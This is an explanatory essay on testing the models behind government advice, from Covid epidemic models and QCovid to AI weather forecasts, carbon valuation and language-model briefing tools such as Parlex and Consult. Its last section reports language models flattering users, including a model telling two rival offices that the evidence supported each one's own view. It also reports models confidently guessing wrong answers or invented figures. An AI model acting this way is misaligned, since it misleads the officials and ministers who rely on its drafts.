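Here $\tau^2$ measures how much the teams disagree beyond what their standard errors would explain. Suppose three teams estimate $R$ at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3, each with a standard error of 0.05. Without $\tau^2$, the combined 95% range would be about 1.01 to 1.12, and ministers would hear that the epidemic was definitely growing. Including $\tau^2$ widens the range to about 0.8 to 1.3, so ministers would hear that the epidemic might be shrinking.

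Many questions could not be answered with a single number, so SPI-M-O's members discussed the evidence and agreed a text. The government later published one of these texts, the *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 2 February 2022* (2022), which SAGE considered on 10 February.

Combining models protects against a bug or an eccentric assumption in any one of them. It also makes it harder for ministers to choose the expert they like best. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, told the inquiry that a prime minister who heard a range of opinions would ask which one to listen to, and would end up relying on one person's view. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, estimated that combining models caused a delay of two days at most.

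But a consensus does not protect against an error that all the teams share. Key advisers admitted to the inquiry that they had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading, the BBC reported. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, told the inquiry that people from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine had dominated SPI-M-O, and that a broader group would have given more robust advice.

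The consensus also hid disagreement from people who read only the minutes. Hallett found that SAGE's minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally recorded how confident the scientists were. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, thought this gave ministers too few options and steered them down a particular route. According to a submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), however, the process did not require anyone to suppress dissent. Both can be true, since scientists may argue freely in a meeting whose minutes record only the outcome. Whitty accepted that this was a potential weakness, but pointed out that he and Vallance described the range of opinion in their briefings and officials could listen to the meetings.

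Hallett concluded that the consensus approach had worked well on balance. She wants future minutes to state the level of confidence and the causes of uncertainty, and advisers to offer a range of options. She argues that recording every variant of opinion would have taken too long. That's probably right, but adding a sentence on the main dissent and what would follow if it were correct would have taken only a few minutes.

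### What ministers asked

Good advice is of limited use to a minister who can't question it. Vallance told the inquiry that Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, struggled with some of the scientific concepts and that advisers had to explain them repeatedly. Johnson sought other views in September 2020, when he met dissenting scientists and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist, but hearing from more experts does not give a prime minister the skill to judge between them.

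The scientists often received poor questions. Vallance said many were "too granular for the evidence that was available", and that SPI-M-O became overwhelmed by requests to model very specific policies. Others were too vague, and the scientists lost time clarifying them. The questions improved after May 2020, when the government set up a simpler structure with a Covid-19 taskforce to handle requests.

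Access to the scientists was also uneven. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's First Minister, complained that her ministers could not question SAGE's scientists directly, and set up a Scottish advisory group. Hallett found that Northern Ireland had "very few, if any, individuals capable of providing informed challenge". Officials from several UK departments attended SAGE meetings and could have disputed the minutes, but Hallett could not establish whether they generally felt able to.

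The modellers did not always know what ministers wanted. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, said that SPI-M-O was slow to study lockdowns in detail because it was not clear to him that such radical measures were politically acceptable. So a guess about politics influenced which policies the models covered in early March 2020. Inspecting the code would not have revealed this, because the missing policy was never in it. A minister could have found out by asking what the scientists had not modelled, and why.

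Hallett recommends a public call for experts willing to advise in an emergency, and wants the Government Office for Science to keep an up-to-date register of them. This should make the advice less dependent on a few well-known groups, but it would do less to improve the skills of the people receiving it.

### QCovid and the shielding list

Officials also needed to know who was most at risk from Covid-19. England's "shielding" list of people advised to stay at home relied at first mainly on specific illnesses and doctors' judgement. A team led by Julia Hippisley-Cox at the University of Oxford built QCovid to combine many risk factors into one score.

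The team fitted QCovid to the records of about 6 million adults, which linked data from GPs with Covid tests, hospital admissions and deaths in early 2020. The method estimates how much each factor, such as age, ethnicity, weight, deprivation or illness, multiplies the risk. If $S_0$ is the chance that a person at baseline risk avoids dying of Covid over the period, and $m$ is someone's combined multiplier, then that person's risk of death is

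$$1 - S_0^{\,m}$$

For example, if the baseline risk is 1 in 10,000 and the multiplier is 50, the risk is about 0.5%.

The team then tested the score on about 2 million adults from GP practices it had not used to build it. The 5% of people with the highest scores accounted for about three-quarters of the Covid deaths. The Office for National Statistics checked QCovid against its own national data on almost 35 million adults and also found that it worked well. CovidSim never had a test like this. QCovid could be tested this way because thousands of people had already died, and because it predicted who was at risk under existing conditions, not what a new policy would do.

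In February 2021 the government used QCovid to add about 1.7 million people to the shielding list. About 800,000 of them were given higher priority for a vaccine. People qualified if their estimated risk of catching and dying of Covid was at least 0.5%, or at least ten times that of someone of the same age and sex without the other risk factors. Validation can show that a score ranks people by risk roughly correctly, but not what the threshold should be. That depends on how much isolation is worth imposing to prevent a death, which is for ministers to decide.

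QCovid also used data from a period when many of the most vulnerable people were already shielding, which would make their risk look lower than if they had gone out as usual. Its results depended on accurate GP records, and the list wrongly included some women who had had diabetes only during a past pregnancy. Patients and their GPs could spot this kind of mistake because each person on the list received a letter, but nobody receives a letter about CovidSim's inputs.

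### Forecasts, outbreak alerts and chatbots since 2025

Flu forecasting in the United States is now much more open than CovidSim was in March 2020. During the 2025–26 winter, as in earlier ones, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public-health agency, collected weekly forecasts of hospital admissions from outside teams. It takes the median of these forecasts, so one extreme forecast has little effect, and health officials can use the result to prepare for a surge. Some teams use machine learning. Flusion, a model from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, is trained on several sources of flu data and was among the most accurate in the 2023–24 season.

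Anyone can download the CDC's dated forecasts and compare them with the hospital admissions that followed. Outsiders can't always inspect the models, because teams don't have to publish their code. But forecasters' public records over several winters give officials some idea of whom to trust when the next emergency starts, and ministers had no such records in March 2020.

Outbreak detection is harder for outsiders to examine. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, which searches news and other public material for signs of new outbreaks. The WHO launched a version with more AI in October 2025. Public-health agencies in more than 110 countries use the system and can compare its alerts with their own reports. An academic or journalist without an account can't see which articles it ranked low or filtered out. If it misses an outbreak, even its users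 may not find out until the disease has spread and someone searches for the early reports.

Health departments' use of chatbots is even harder for outsiders to check. In September 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services gave ChatGPT to its staff. A few months earlier, a commission led by its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had published a report on children's health that cited studies that do not exist. Outsiders can check the references in a finished document, but they can't see what an official asked the chatbot, or which evidence it left out of a summary, unless the department releases the records or a court or Congress demands them.

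## Climate policy models and AI weather forecasts

Outsiders can test weather forecasts, which now rely heavily on machine learning, about as thoroughly as any advice a government receives. They can compare a forecast of 38°C for Thursday with the temperature that day. The estimate that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $190 of damage, spread over a century or more, comes from policy models with little or no machine learning. Ministers have to decide before anyone can know whether the estimate was right, so checking it mostly means arguing about its assumptions.

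### Learning the weather from old maps

A traditional forecast comes from a supercomputer that solves the equations of physics for moving air. An AI weather model skips most or all of the equations and learns from past weather instead. Its main training data is ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body. ERA5 combines old observations with a physics model that fills the gaps, producing a complete map of temperature, wind and pressure for every hour.

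During training, the model receives the map for one moment and predicts the map for six hours later. It compares its prediction with ERA5, slightly adjusts millions of internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this over about four decades of weather. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, describe the prediction step as advancing the atmosphere from one date to the next. To forecast ten days ahead, the trained model makes 40 six-hour forecasts in a row, starting each new one from the last.

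AI weather forecasts still start from a map of current conditions produced by a physics-based system. According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), most AI weather models depend on such a system for both training and forecasting. A government that shut down its physics model to save money would therefore lose its AI forecasts too, unless it got the starting maps from another country.

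ECMWF began running its AI model alongside its physics model on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that the AI model was up to 20% better on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. In July 2025 ECMWF added an ensemble, a set of 51 forecasts with slight variations that shows the range of possible weather, though at a lower resolution than the physics model's.

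The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the US weather service, followed in December 2025 with three forecasting systems that use AI. It built the basic one by adapting a Google DeepMind model (Wang, Cui and colleagues, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, 2025). TechSpot reports that a 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the usual computing, not counting the energy used for training. NOAA's AI ensemble gives useful forecasts 18 to 24 hours further ahead than its physics-based ensemble, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

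These are the agencies' own figures, and "up to 20%" describes only the best results. NOAA found that a hybrid of the two ensembles consistently beat either one alone. This suggests that AI and physics models make partly different mistakes, so each can serve as a check on the other. The ECB's inflation forest is less useful as a check because its forecasts closely track the staff's.

### Can a model forecast heat it has never seen?

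The Czech central bank's forest model failed when inflation left the range of its training data. An AI weather model might fail in the same way in a record heatwave, when the public most needs a warning. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the weather of 2020, which included more than 160,000 heat records, counting each grid square and time separately. Most of the AI models tested forecast ordinary temperatures better than ECMWF's main physics model, but the physics model was more accurate on record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The more a heat record exceeded the previous one, the more the AI models underestimated it.

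Two other teams disputed the conclusion in October 2026. Each AI model in that test had issued a single forecast, and training tends to pull such a forecast towards the middle of the possible outcomes. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model in the test, was trained to minimise the square of its error. Suppose a town whose record is 40°C is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C on Thursday. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39°C, so even a perfect model trained this way would not forecast a record. An ensemble, which produces many forecasts, could put half of them above 40°C, and the weather service could issue a warning.

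*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ensemble forecasts for 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction, of a kind that many weather services already apply, closed this gap by reducing the physics ensemble's share to 9–16%. WeatherNext 2 still did clearly better than the corrected ensemble on scores that also count false alarms.

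Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found that four AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records, with mixed results for wind. Their scores for record heat were 18–34% better two days ahead and 2–10% better ten days ahead. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's two-day gain came from occasions when no record fell, because it gave less weight to records that didn't happen. It was hardly any better when a record did fall. This gain is therefore less useful than the overall score suggests to an emergency planner who fears a missed heatwave much more than a false alarm.

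The result also depends on which data researchers compare the forecasts with. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the 2020 forecasts and found that the AI models had smaller errors on temperature records when checked against ERA5, but the physics model did better when checked against ECMWF's operational starting maps. Neither dataset consists of direct measurements, although Wessel and colleagues found that weather station readings supported their own result.

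These tests are good evidence that AI can forecast unprecedented heat. They do not show how well it forecasts the most extreme heat, because both cover only 2022 and Van Velthoven and colleagues had 28 examples of such heat, some of them probably from the same heatwave.

Tropical cyclones are a more practical example of why relying on one score is risky. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 beat the physics ensemble at locating about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025. But it underestimated the storms' peak winds, and the physics ensemble's estimates were closer. An official could reasonably use the AI forecast to decide which coast to evacuate and the physics forecast to judge whether the shelters can withstand the wind.

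Researchers who had not built the models did all this checking, and they could do it because past forecasts or working code were available. Even so, Chalumeau and colleagues used more than 6,000 hours of high-end chip time to generate forecasts for one set of storms. Outside researchers can get NOAA's AI forecasts through data feeds run by NSF Unidata, a service for universities. Private models can be harder to examine, and Zhang told Physics World that some of the newest ones from big technology companies are not public.

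### Monsoon forecasts by text message

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry used AI forecasts to tell farmers when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers who sow too early can lose their seed in a dry spell, and those who wait too long lose part of the growing season. The Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, a University of Chicago project that worked with the ministry, says 38 million farmers received a forecast of the monsoon's onset four weeks in advance.

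The ministry relied on more than a supplier's word when choosing which model to use. According to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, researchers from Chicago, Berkeley and two Indian universities compared the candidates and found that Google's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AI model predicted the monsoon best. They then blended the two with the India Meteorological Department's historical rainfall records. The non-profit Precision Development (2025) designed the messages and tested them with farmers, and the programme reached 13 states.

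Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* shows the forecast correctly predicting a two-week dry spell 15 days ahead. That's impressive, but it is one event that the supplier chose to show. A fair test would compare every forecast in every district, including the wrong ones, with the rainfall records. It is harder to measure whether the forecasts helped farmers earn more, because that would require a comparison with similar farmers who didn't receive them. The university, Precision Development and Google all took part in the project, so none of them is an independent judge of it.

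### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to a price

An integrated assessment model represents the climate and the economy in one set of equations. Governments use such models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the monetary damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

The model first calculates how much a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the world. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, gives a best estimate of about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes emitted, so one tonne adds about 0.45 trillionths of a degree.

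A "damage function" then turns warming into lost output. Suppose that the share of world output lost each year at a warming of $T$ degrees is

$$D = 0.0025\,T^2$$

so that 2°C of warming costs 1% of output and 4°C costs 4%. Once the world is 2°C warmer, damage rises at a rate of 1% of output per extra degree. In a world economy of $100 trillion, that is $1 trillion a year per degree, so our one tonne costs 45 cents a year.

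Finally the model adds up the damage over all future years, counting later damage for less. The rate at which it shrinks is the discount rate, $r$. If the 45 cents grows by 1.5% a year along with the economy, the total is

$$\text{social cost of carbon} = \frac{0.45}{r - 0.015}$$

which comes to $90 at a discount rate of 2%, $30 at 3% and $13 at 5%.

Real models include much more, such as delays in warming and regional differences. Analysts also run them many times with randomly chosen inputs to get a range of answers. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank that opposes the models' use, objects that the results are highly sensitive to assumptions. It is right about that. Even in the simplified version, doubling the damage function doubles the price, and lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% triples it.

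The damage function is scientifically the weakest step. Economists estimate it from the effects of past temperatures on harvests, deaths and output, then extend it to a world 3°C or 4°C warmer that nobody has observed. As with forecasts of record heat, this means going beyond past observations, but here there is no test year to check the result against. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used three published damage functions for its 2023 estimate, according to the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research group at New York University. All three could share a mistake, though, as could the epidemic models.

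### What $1,000 of damage in 2126 is worth

Analysts calculate the present value of damage in 100 years as

$$\text{present value} = \frac{\text{damage}}{(1+r)^{100}}$$

At a discount rate of 2%, $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth about $138 today. At 3% it is worth $52, and at 5% it is worth $8. An analyst who picks 5% is saying that a government should spend no more than $8 now to prevent that damage.

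Many economists build the rate from three numbers:

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate of income per person, and $\eta$ sets how much less an extra dollar will matter to our descendants if they are richer. The last number, $\delta$, discounts people's wellbeing merely because they will live later. Forecasters can estimate $g$, but whether a grandchild's suffering counts for less than ours because it comes later is a moral question that can't be settled with data.

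Nicholas Stern, who reviewed climate economics for the British government in 2006, thought that the welfare of future generations should count almost equally with ours and set $\delta$ at 0.1%. With $\eta$ at 1 and growth at 1.3%, this gave a discount rate of 1.4%. The American economist William Nordhaus argued that the rate should match the returns people get on investments, since money spent on cutting emissions could otherwise be invested and grow for future generations. His model used about 5.5%. Damage of $1,000 a century from now is worth $249 today at Stern's rate and $5 at Nordhaus's. Nordhaus's argument is strong, but it too contains a moral judgement, because it uses the preferences of today's investors to decide for people who are not yet born.

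A minister can question the discount rate without reading any code. They can ask which rate the analysts used, why they chose it, and what the answer would be at two others. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) explains discounting to members of the US Congress in one paragraph without any mathematics. Campaigners on both sides already question the choice of rate. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised an EPA power-plant rule for relying on a 2% rate. The Institute for Policy Integrity's *How Updated Climate Damage Values and Discount Rates Will Affect Regulatory Analysis* argued that an earlier vehicle proposal used outdated values, and that newer damage estimates and discount rates would raise the proposal's net benefit from $1.6 trillion to $3.1 trillion.

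### The American carbon value, from $1 to $380 to none

US agencies have used a carbon value in their rules since 2008, when a federal court ruled on fuel-efficiency standards. The Congressional Research Service gives these official estimates per tonne:

| Year | Issued by | Damage counted | Discount rate | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Interagency group (Obama) | Worldwide | 2.5% | $50 |
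| 2019 | EPA (Trump) | US only | 3% or 7% | $8 or $1 |
| 2021 | Interagency group (Biden) | Worldwide | 2.5% | $89 |
| 2023 | EPA (Biden) | Worldwide | 2.5% or 1.5% | $140 or $380 |

The estimates from 2010, 2021 and 2023 are for a tonne emitted in 2030. They use dollars of different years, so part of the rise since 2010 is inflation. The 2021 and 2023 estimates use the same year's dollars and can be compared at a discount rate of 2.5%. At that rate, the value rose 57%, from $89 to $140, mainly because of newer research on climate and damage, although the EPA also changed its method of discounting. Lowering the rate from 2.5% to 1.5% multiplied the 2023 value by 2.7, a larger effect than that of years of new research. In 2019, the Trump administration had reached $1 with models similar to those behind the earlier estimates, by leaving out damage abroad and discounting at 7%.

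In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the interagency group and withdrew its estimates. The White House regulatory office went further in May, when Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, told agencies that they would need to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. He argued that the uncertainties, including the choice of discount rate, were too great. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported that the guidance revoked the best-known value, $190 per tonne.

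Clark has a point, because if official estimates can range from $1 to $380, a government can pick a number to suit its policy. But a cost-benefit analysis that leaves out climate damage in effect values it at zero, which is lower than any of the earlier estimates, including those of Trump's first administration.

The EPA's repeal of greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles in February 2026 shows the effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) reports that the agency expected the repeal to add 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions by 2055. The agency put no dollar value on the climate damage or on the health effects of other pollutants. Its four scenarios ranged from a net loss of $180 billion for the country to a net gain of $920 billion. In 2024 the EPA had estimated the net benefit of introducing the latest of these standards at about $2.3 trillion.

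Anyone can test how much the missing number matters by dividing $920 billion by 8.3 billion tonnes, which gives about $111 per tonne. If a tonne does more damage than that, the repeal loses money even in the EPA's most favourable scenario. The 2021 value of $89 would leave that scenario with a small gain, and the 2023 value of $140 would turn it into a loss. The check is rough because the emissions are spread over decades and the figures use dollars of different years.

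The fuel assumptions are just as questionable. Only one of the four scenarios used the government's standard fuel-price projections and counted fuel costs for the whole period, and it was presumably the one that showed a loss. The others assumed that oil would fall to $47 a barrel, ignored fuel costs after two and a half years, or both. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* pointed out that Trump advertised $1.3 trillion in savings without mentioning that the repeal's costs exceeded those savings in the EPA's own analysis.

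In September 2026 the EPA also repealed most of its 2024 carbon limits for power plants. EPA (2026) estimated the savings at up to $310 billion. Chemnick (2025), in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*, found that the analysis behind the proposal did not put a dollar value on the climate damage. Jones (2026), in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, reported that challenges to the vehicle and power-plant decisions were before the federal courts on 19 November 2026. For now, the US government has no standard carbon value, although states can use their own.

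### Emulators, and how to catch a bad one

A full climate model can take weeks or months on a supercomputer to simulate one path of emissions, so nobody can run it for every policy a minister might consider. Instead, researchers run it for a few paths, fit a faster model called an emulator to the results, and use the emulator to estimate the rest. The EPA's 2023 carbon values relied on a simple emulator with a handful of equations. Machine-learning emulators are newer and can produce detailed maps. One of them, ACE2, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, simulates about 1,500 years of climate per day of computing.

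NOAA also calls its basic AI weather model an emulator, but that model's forecasts can be compared with the actual weather every day. A climate emulator needs a different test. A checker should hold back entire emission paths from its training data, not just random years, because 2041 and 2042 on the same path are so alike that the emulator could do well by copying the neighbouring year. The paths held back should include unusual ones, such as a sudden cut in emissions, since a government may want advice on them. The checker should also confirm that the emulator does not create water or energy from nothing.

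Comparing an AI model with a much simpler method is also useful. In 2025 Björn Lütjens and colleagues at MIT tried a method that just scales each region's climate with the global average temperature. On a widely used benchmark, it predicted regional temperature and rainfall better than a neural network with 100 million parameters.

An emulator that passes all these tests will still reproduce the errors of the climate model it imitates, so checkers need results from several climate models. Many of these results are in a public archive, so a university team can do much of the work. If the archive has nothing like the policy in question, however, only a centre that runs a full climate model can produce the missing simulation. A sound emulator makes sensitivity analysis much easier, because it is fast enough to do thousands of runs without a supercomputer, which CovidSim required.

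### Who can still do the testing

ECMWF and NOAA have the observations, computers and specialists to test weather models, but they are also testing their own products. University researchers provide independent checks, and they also provided much of the expertise for the monsoon forecasts. In the United States, the experts on carbon values were mainly in the EPA and the interagency group, and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed their methods in 2017.

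The US National Weather Service lost more than 500 staff in 2025 through dismissals and early retirement. As a result, some of its offices launched fewer weather balloons, which supply data on current conditions that both physics and AI models need to start a forecast. In August 2025 the service got permission to hire up to 450 people. AI forecasts use less computing, but they still need people to collect the data and notice when a forecast looks wrong.

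The EPA announced in July 2025 that it would close its research office and cut its total staff from about 16,200 that January to about 12,400. The research office did not produce the carbon values, so its closure affects them less than it might seem. The office did study the health effects of air pollution, which the EPA also left out of its vehicle analysis because it considered them too uncertain. The agency's environmental economists published a working paper on climate damage to Americans in 2025, after the president's order. So the EPA still had staff who could estimate the damage, but the White House had told it not to use such estimates.

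In December 2025 the White House announced plans to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, which develops one of the main American climate models. If the breakup ends that work, the country will have fewer people who can run the slow simulations needed to check a fast emulator.

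## Language models in the drafting of policy advice

Officials have to turn forecasts of inflation or rainfall into briefings that ministers can read, and they increasingly get the first draft from a language model. A briefing can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the best objection to a policy, so checking it requires looking for omissions.

### From a question to a page of briefing

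Parlex is a British government tool for searching parliamentary records. It is a useful example because its makers, a government team called the Incubator for AI that builds software for civil servants, have described how it works. Ministers' private offices use Parlex to prepare briefings and debates. It had about 400 registered pilot users, according to *Parlex*, the December 2025 entry by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in Britain's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithmic tools that government bodies use.

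Suppose an official has to prepare a minister for a debate on digital identity cards. Parlex has already converted each speech and written answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the official's question in the same way and looks for the closest passages. A common measure of closeness is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

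where $q$ is the list for the question and $d$ the list for a passage. The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A speech about police demanding people's papers can therefore match a question about identity cards without sharing a word with it. But only the top-ranked passages go forward, and one just below the cut-off has no influence on the summary.

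A larger omission comes from the records Parlex holds. Its copy of Hansard, the record of debates, starts in 2020, and its written questions start in 2014. Parliament passed an Identity Cards Act in 2006 and repealed it in 2010, so the debates on the country's last identity card scheme are missing, and the minister would not see that from the summary.

Parlex then puts the retrieved passages into a prompt, along with details of the speakers and of the official's role and task. A prompt can hold only a limited number of tokens, which are common fragments of words. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in Parlex, takes about 128,000. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives a limit of a million for Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon. If an inspection report runs to 10,000 tokens, the first model can read 12 such reports at once and the second 100, so a person or a ranking rule still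 has to choose which ones to include.

Finally, the model writes the briefing, a step that *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) explains for policymakers. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one partly by chance, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce two different briefings. After the words "the scheme would cost £", the model has to add another token. If the retrieved passages contain the cost, the model will probably copy it. If they don't, it may produce a plausible figure in the same confident style.

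### How often leading models guess

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can only raise the score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that scoreboards therefore favour models that guess over more careful ones. If a test also takes away a point for a wrong answer, a guess with probability $p$ of being right adds $2p - 1$ points on average, so guessing helps only when $p$ is above one half.

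Artificial Analysis scores its own test, AA-Omniscience, in this second way. The original version had 6,000 questions, and its topics included public policy and taxation (Artificial Analysis (2025) announced it that November). Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines a "hallucination rate" as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

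This metric is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of holding back, counting only the questions it did not get right. The October figures below come from the Gemini article, and the November ones from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Effort setting | Published | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% |
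| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November | 59% |

A rate of 50% does not mean that half of all answers are wrong. Out of 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58 right and about 5 wrong, while the published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 imply about 65 right and 17 wrong. Which is better for a ministry depends on how reliably its officials catch mistakes. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate also drops from 11% to 4% at medium effort, and an official may well not know which setting the department has bought.

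The questions test what a model can recall without documents or search tools (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). A tool like Parlex supplies documents, which should make invention rarer, but these figures don't measure by how much, or how often models leave out relevant material. A better test for briefings would compare each draft with its source documents, as Artificial Analysis already does for legal work, where a draft with any material invention gets no credit.

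### The same evidence, two answers

When he was Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. According to AlgorithmWatch, New Scientist obtained this prompt and six others through a freedom-of-information request. The question assumes that the businesses are slow. A model that accepts this assumption will supply reasons, when it might be more useful to ask whether it is true.

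To test how far this kind of agreement can go, AlgorithmWatch had a model answer two emails about AI regulation. One was from the office of a centre-left German politician who worried about market concentration, the other from the office of the conservative Friedrich Merz, who worried about the burden on firms. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. In its draft replies, the model told the first office that the evidence supported strong regulation and the second that it supported caution, each with "medium confidence".

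The emails differed in the worries they stated as well as in party, and the model was instructed to be as helpful as possible to the recipient, so the test can't show which of these reversed the answer. AlgorithmWatch also found cases where similar changes made no difference, and it did not try to measure how often such changes affect the answer. The result should still concern a minister's private office. Some official guidance recommends telling the chatbot which minister a briefing is for, and an office that also adds the minister's opinion may get that opinion back labelled as evidence.

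The name attached to an argument can also affect how a language model rates it. When AlgorithmWatch asked for a rating of one argument for nuclear power, it scored 0.78 out of 1 under the name of a research institute at ETH Zurich, but 0.58 under the name of the Swiss Energy Foundation. The reason given for the lower score was that the foundation opposes nuclear power and was unlikely to have made the argument. That suspicion was reasonable, but the rating was supposed to measure the strength of the argument. Many people would draw the opposite conclusion, that an argument must be good if it persuades its opponents.

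Political slant can enter through training. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) cites a study of 43 models in which 76% leaned towards the Democrats in the 2024 US presidential race, and another in which a chatbot's politics shifted with the language of the question. Slant can also enter through the documents a system finds. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reports tests by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, in which nearly a fifth of chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine cited Russian state media or sources linked to Russian intelligence. An official who reads only the summary may not see whether a chatbot is endorsing a source or just citing it.

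### What governments have announced and what they run

DSIT credits Parlex with cutting research "from hours to minutes", but the register entry has no figures under model performance, only a note that evaluation is in progress. Although the entry mentions legislation and case law among the searchable records, its list of data sources contains only debates, written questions and details about members. It also still contains a working note about whether a language model should interpret users' requests. Outsiders have to rely on this entry, and its flaws suggest that nobody read it closely before publishing it, though they don't show that Parlex works badly.

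The evidence is better for Consult, the same team's tool for sorting the public's responses to government consultations. According to DSIT's *Consult*, the software labels responses as agreeing or disagreeing, generates topics from them, merges duplicates, rewrites the topics in neutral language and matches them to the responses. For example, an objection that a ban would ruin small shops might become the topic "effect on small shops".

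The Scottish Government used Consult on a consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Its experts refined the themes and, because this was the first live use, also went through every response themselves. French, Ryall and colleagues (2026), in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, compared the results using the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the tool's labels that the experts agreed with and $R$ is the share of the experts' labels that the tool found. Consult scored 0.76. That could mean 76% on both measures, or 90% on one and 66% on the other. The tool and the experts ranked the themes almost identically by how common they were.

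Such a ranking helps show what worries most people, but it does not measure whether the tool preserves an unusual and important point. A surgeon who has spotted a dangerous loophole counts for no more than anyone else, so the ranking could be perfect even if nobody reads the most useful sentence in the consultation. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports that the median human review took 23 seconds, which is enough time to check the label on a short answer but hardly enough to think about a difficult one.

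Automation bias can also inflate agreement scores if reviewers see the machine's labels first. The UK Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre for AI, took this into account when they evaluated a separate consultation tool. They first ran the more demanding test, comparing the tool's output with analysis by people who had not seen it. Then, in a live pilot, they compared the output with the work of reviewers who could see and change it.

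Neither design tests what happens when people try to cheat. An interviewee in Tech Policy Press' *Governments are using AI to draft legislation. What could possibly go wrong?* warns that foreign states could flood a consultation with plausible machine-written submissions. A tool that counts themes would then present the concerns those states chose as the public's.

Ministers want to cut back requirements to consult the public. Nick Thomas-Symonds, the Cabinet Office minister in charge, told Parliament in April 2026 that language models were identifying every duty to consult in the statute book, along with the department responsible and the circumstances that trigger the duty (*Government Departments*, 2026). When asked about human oversight, he said that AI was identifying the requirements and that ministers still made the decisions (*Public Consultation*, 2026). He did not explain how anyone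 would check whether the list was complete.

Testing the model's list of duties for omissions would not be hard. Lawyers could read a random sample of Acts and list the duties by hand. If they found 300 and the model had found them all, they could be about 95% confident that it was missing no more than roughly 1%. An official who trusts an incomplete list may skip a consultation that the law requires, and a court could then strike down the policy. A wrong description of a duty could be worse, since a minister might abolish the duty without realising whom it protects.

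British officials also told Dunn that an act of parliament already contains text from a language model. They did not announce it, and Dunn does not identify the act, so outsiders cannot examine the wording. The officials had been amused by a Financial Times headline in April 2025 about the United Arab Emirates becoming the first country to write laws with AI.

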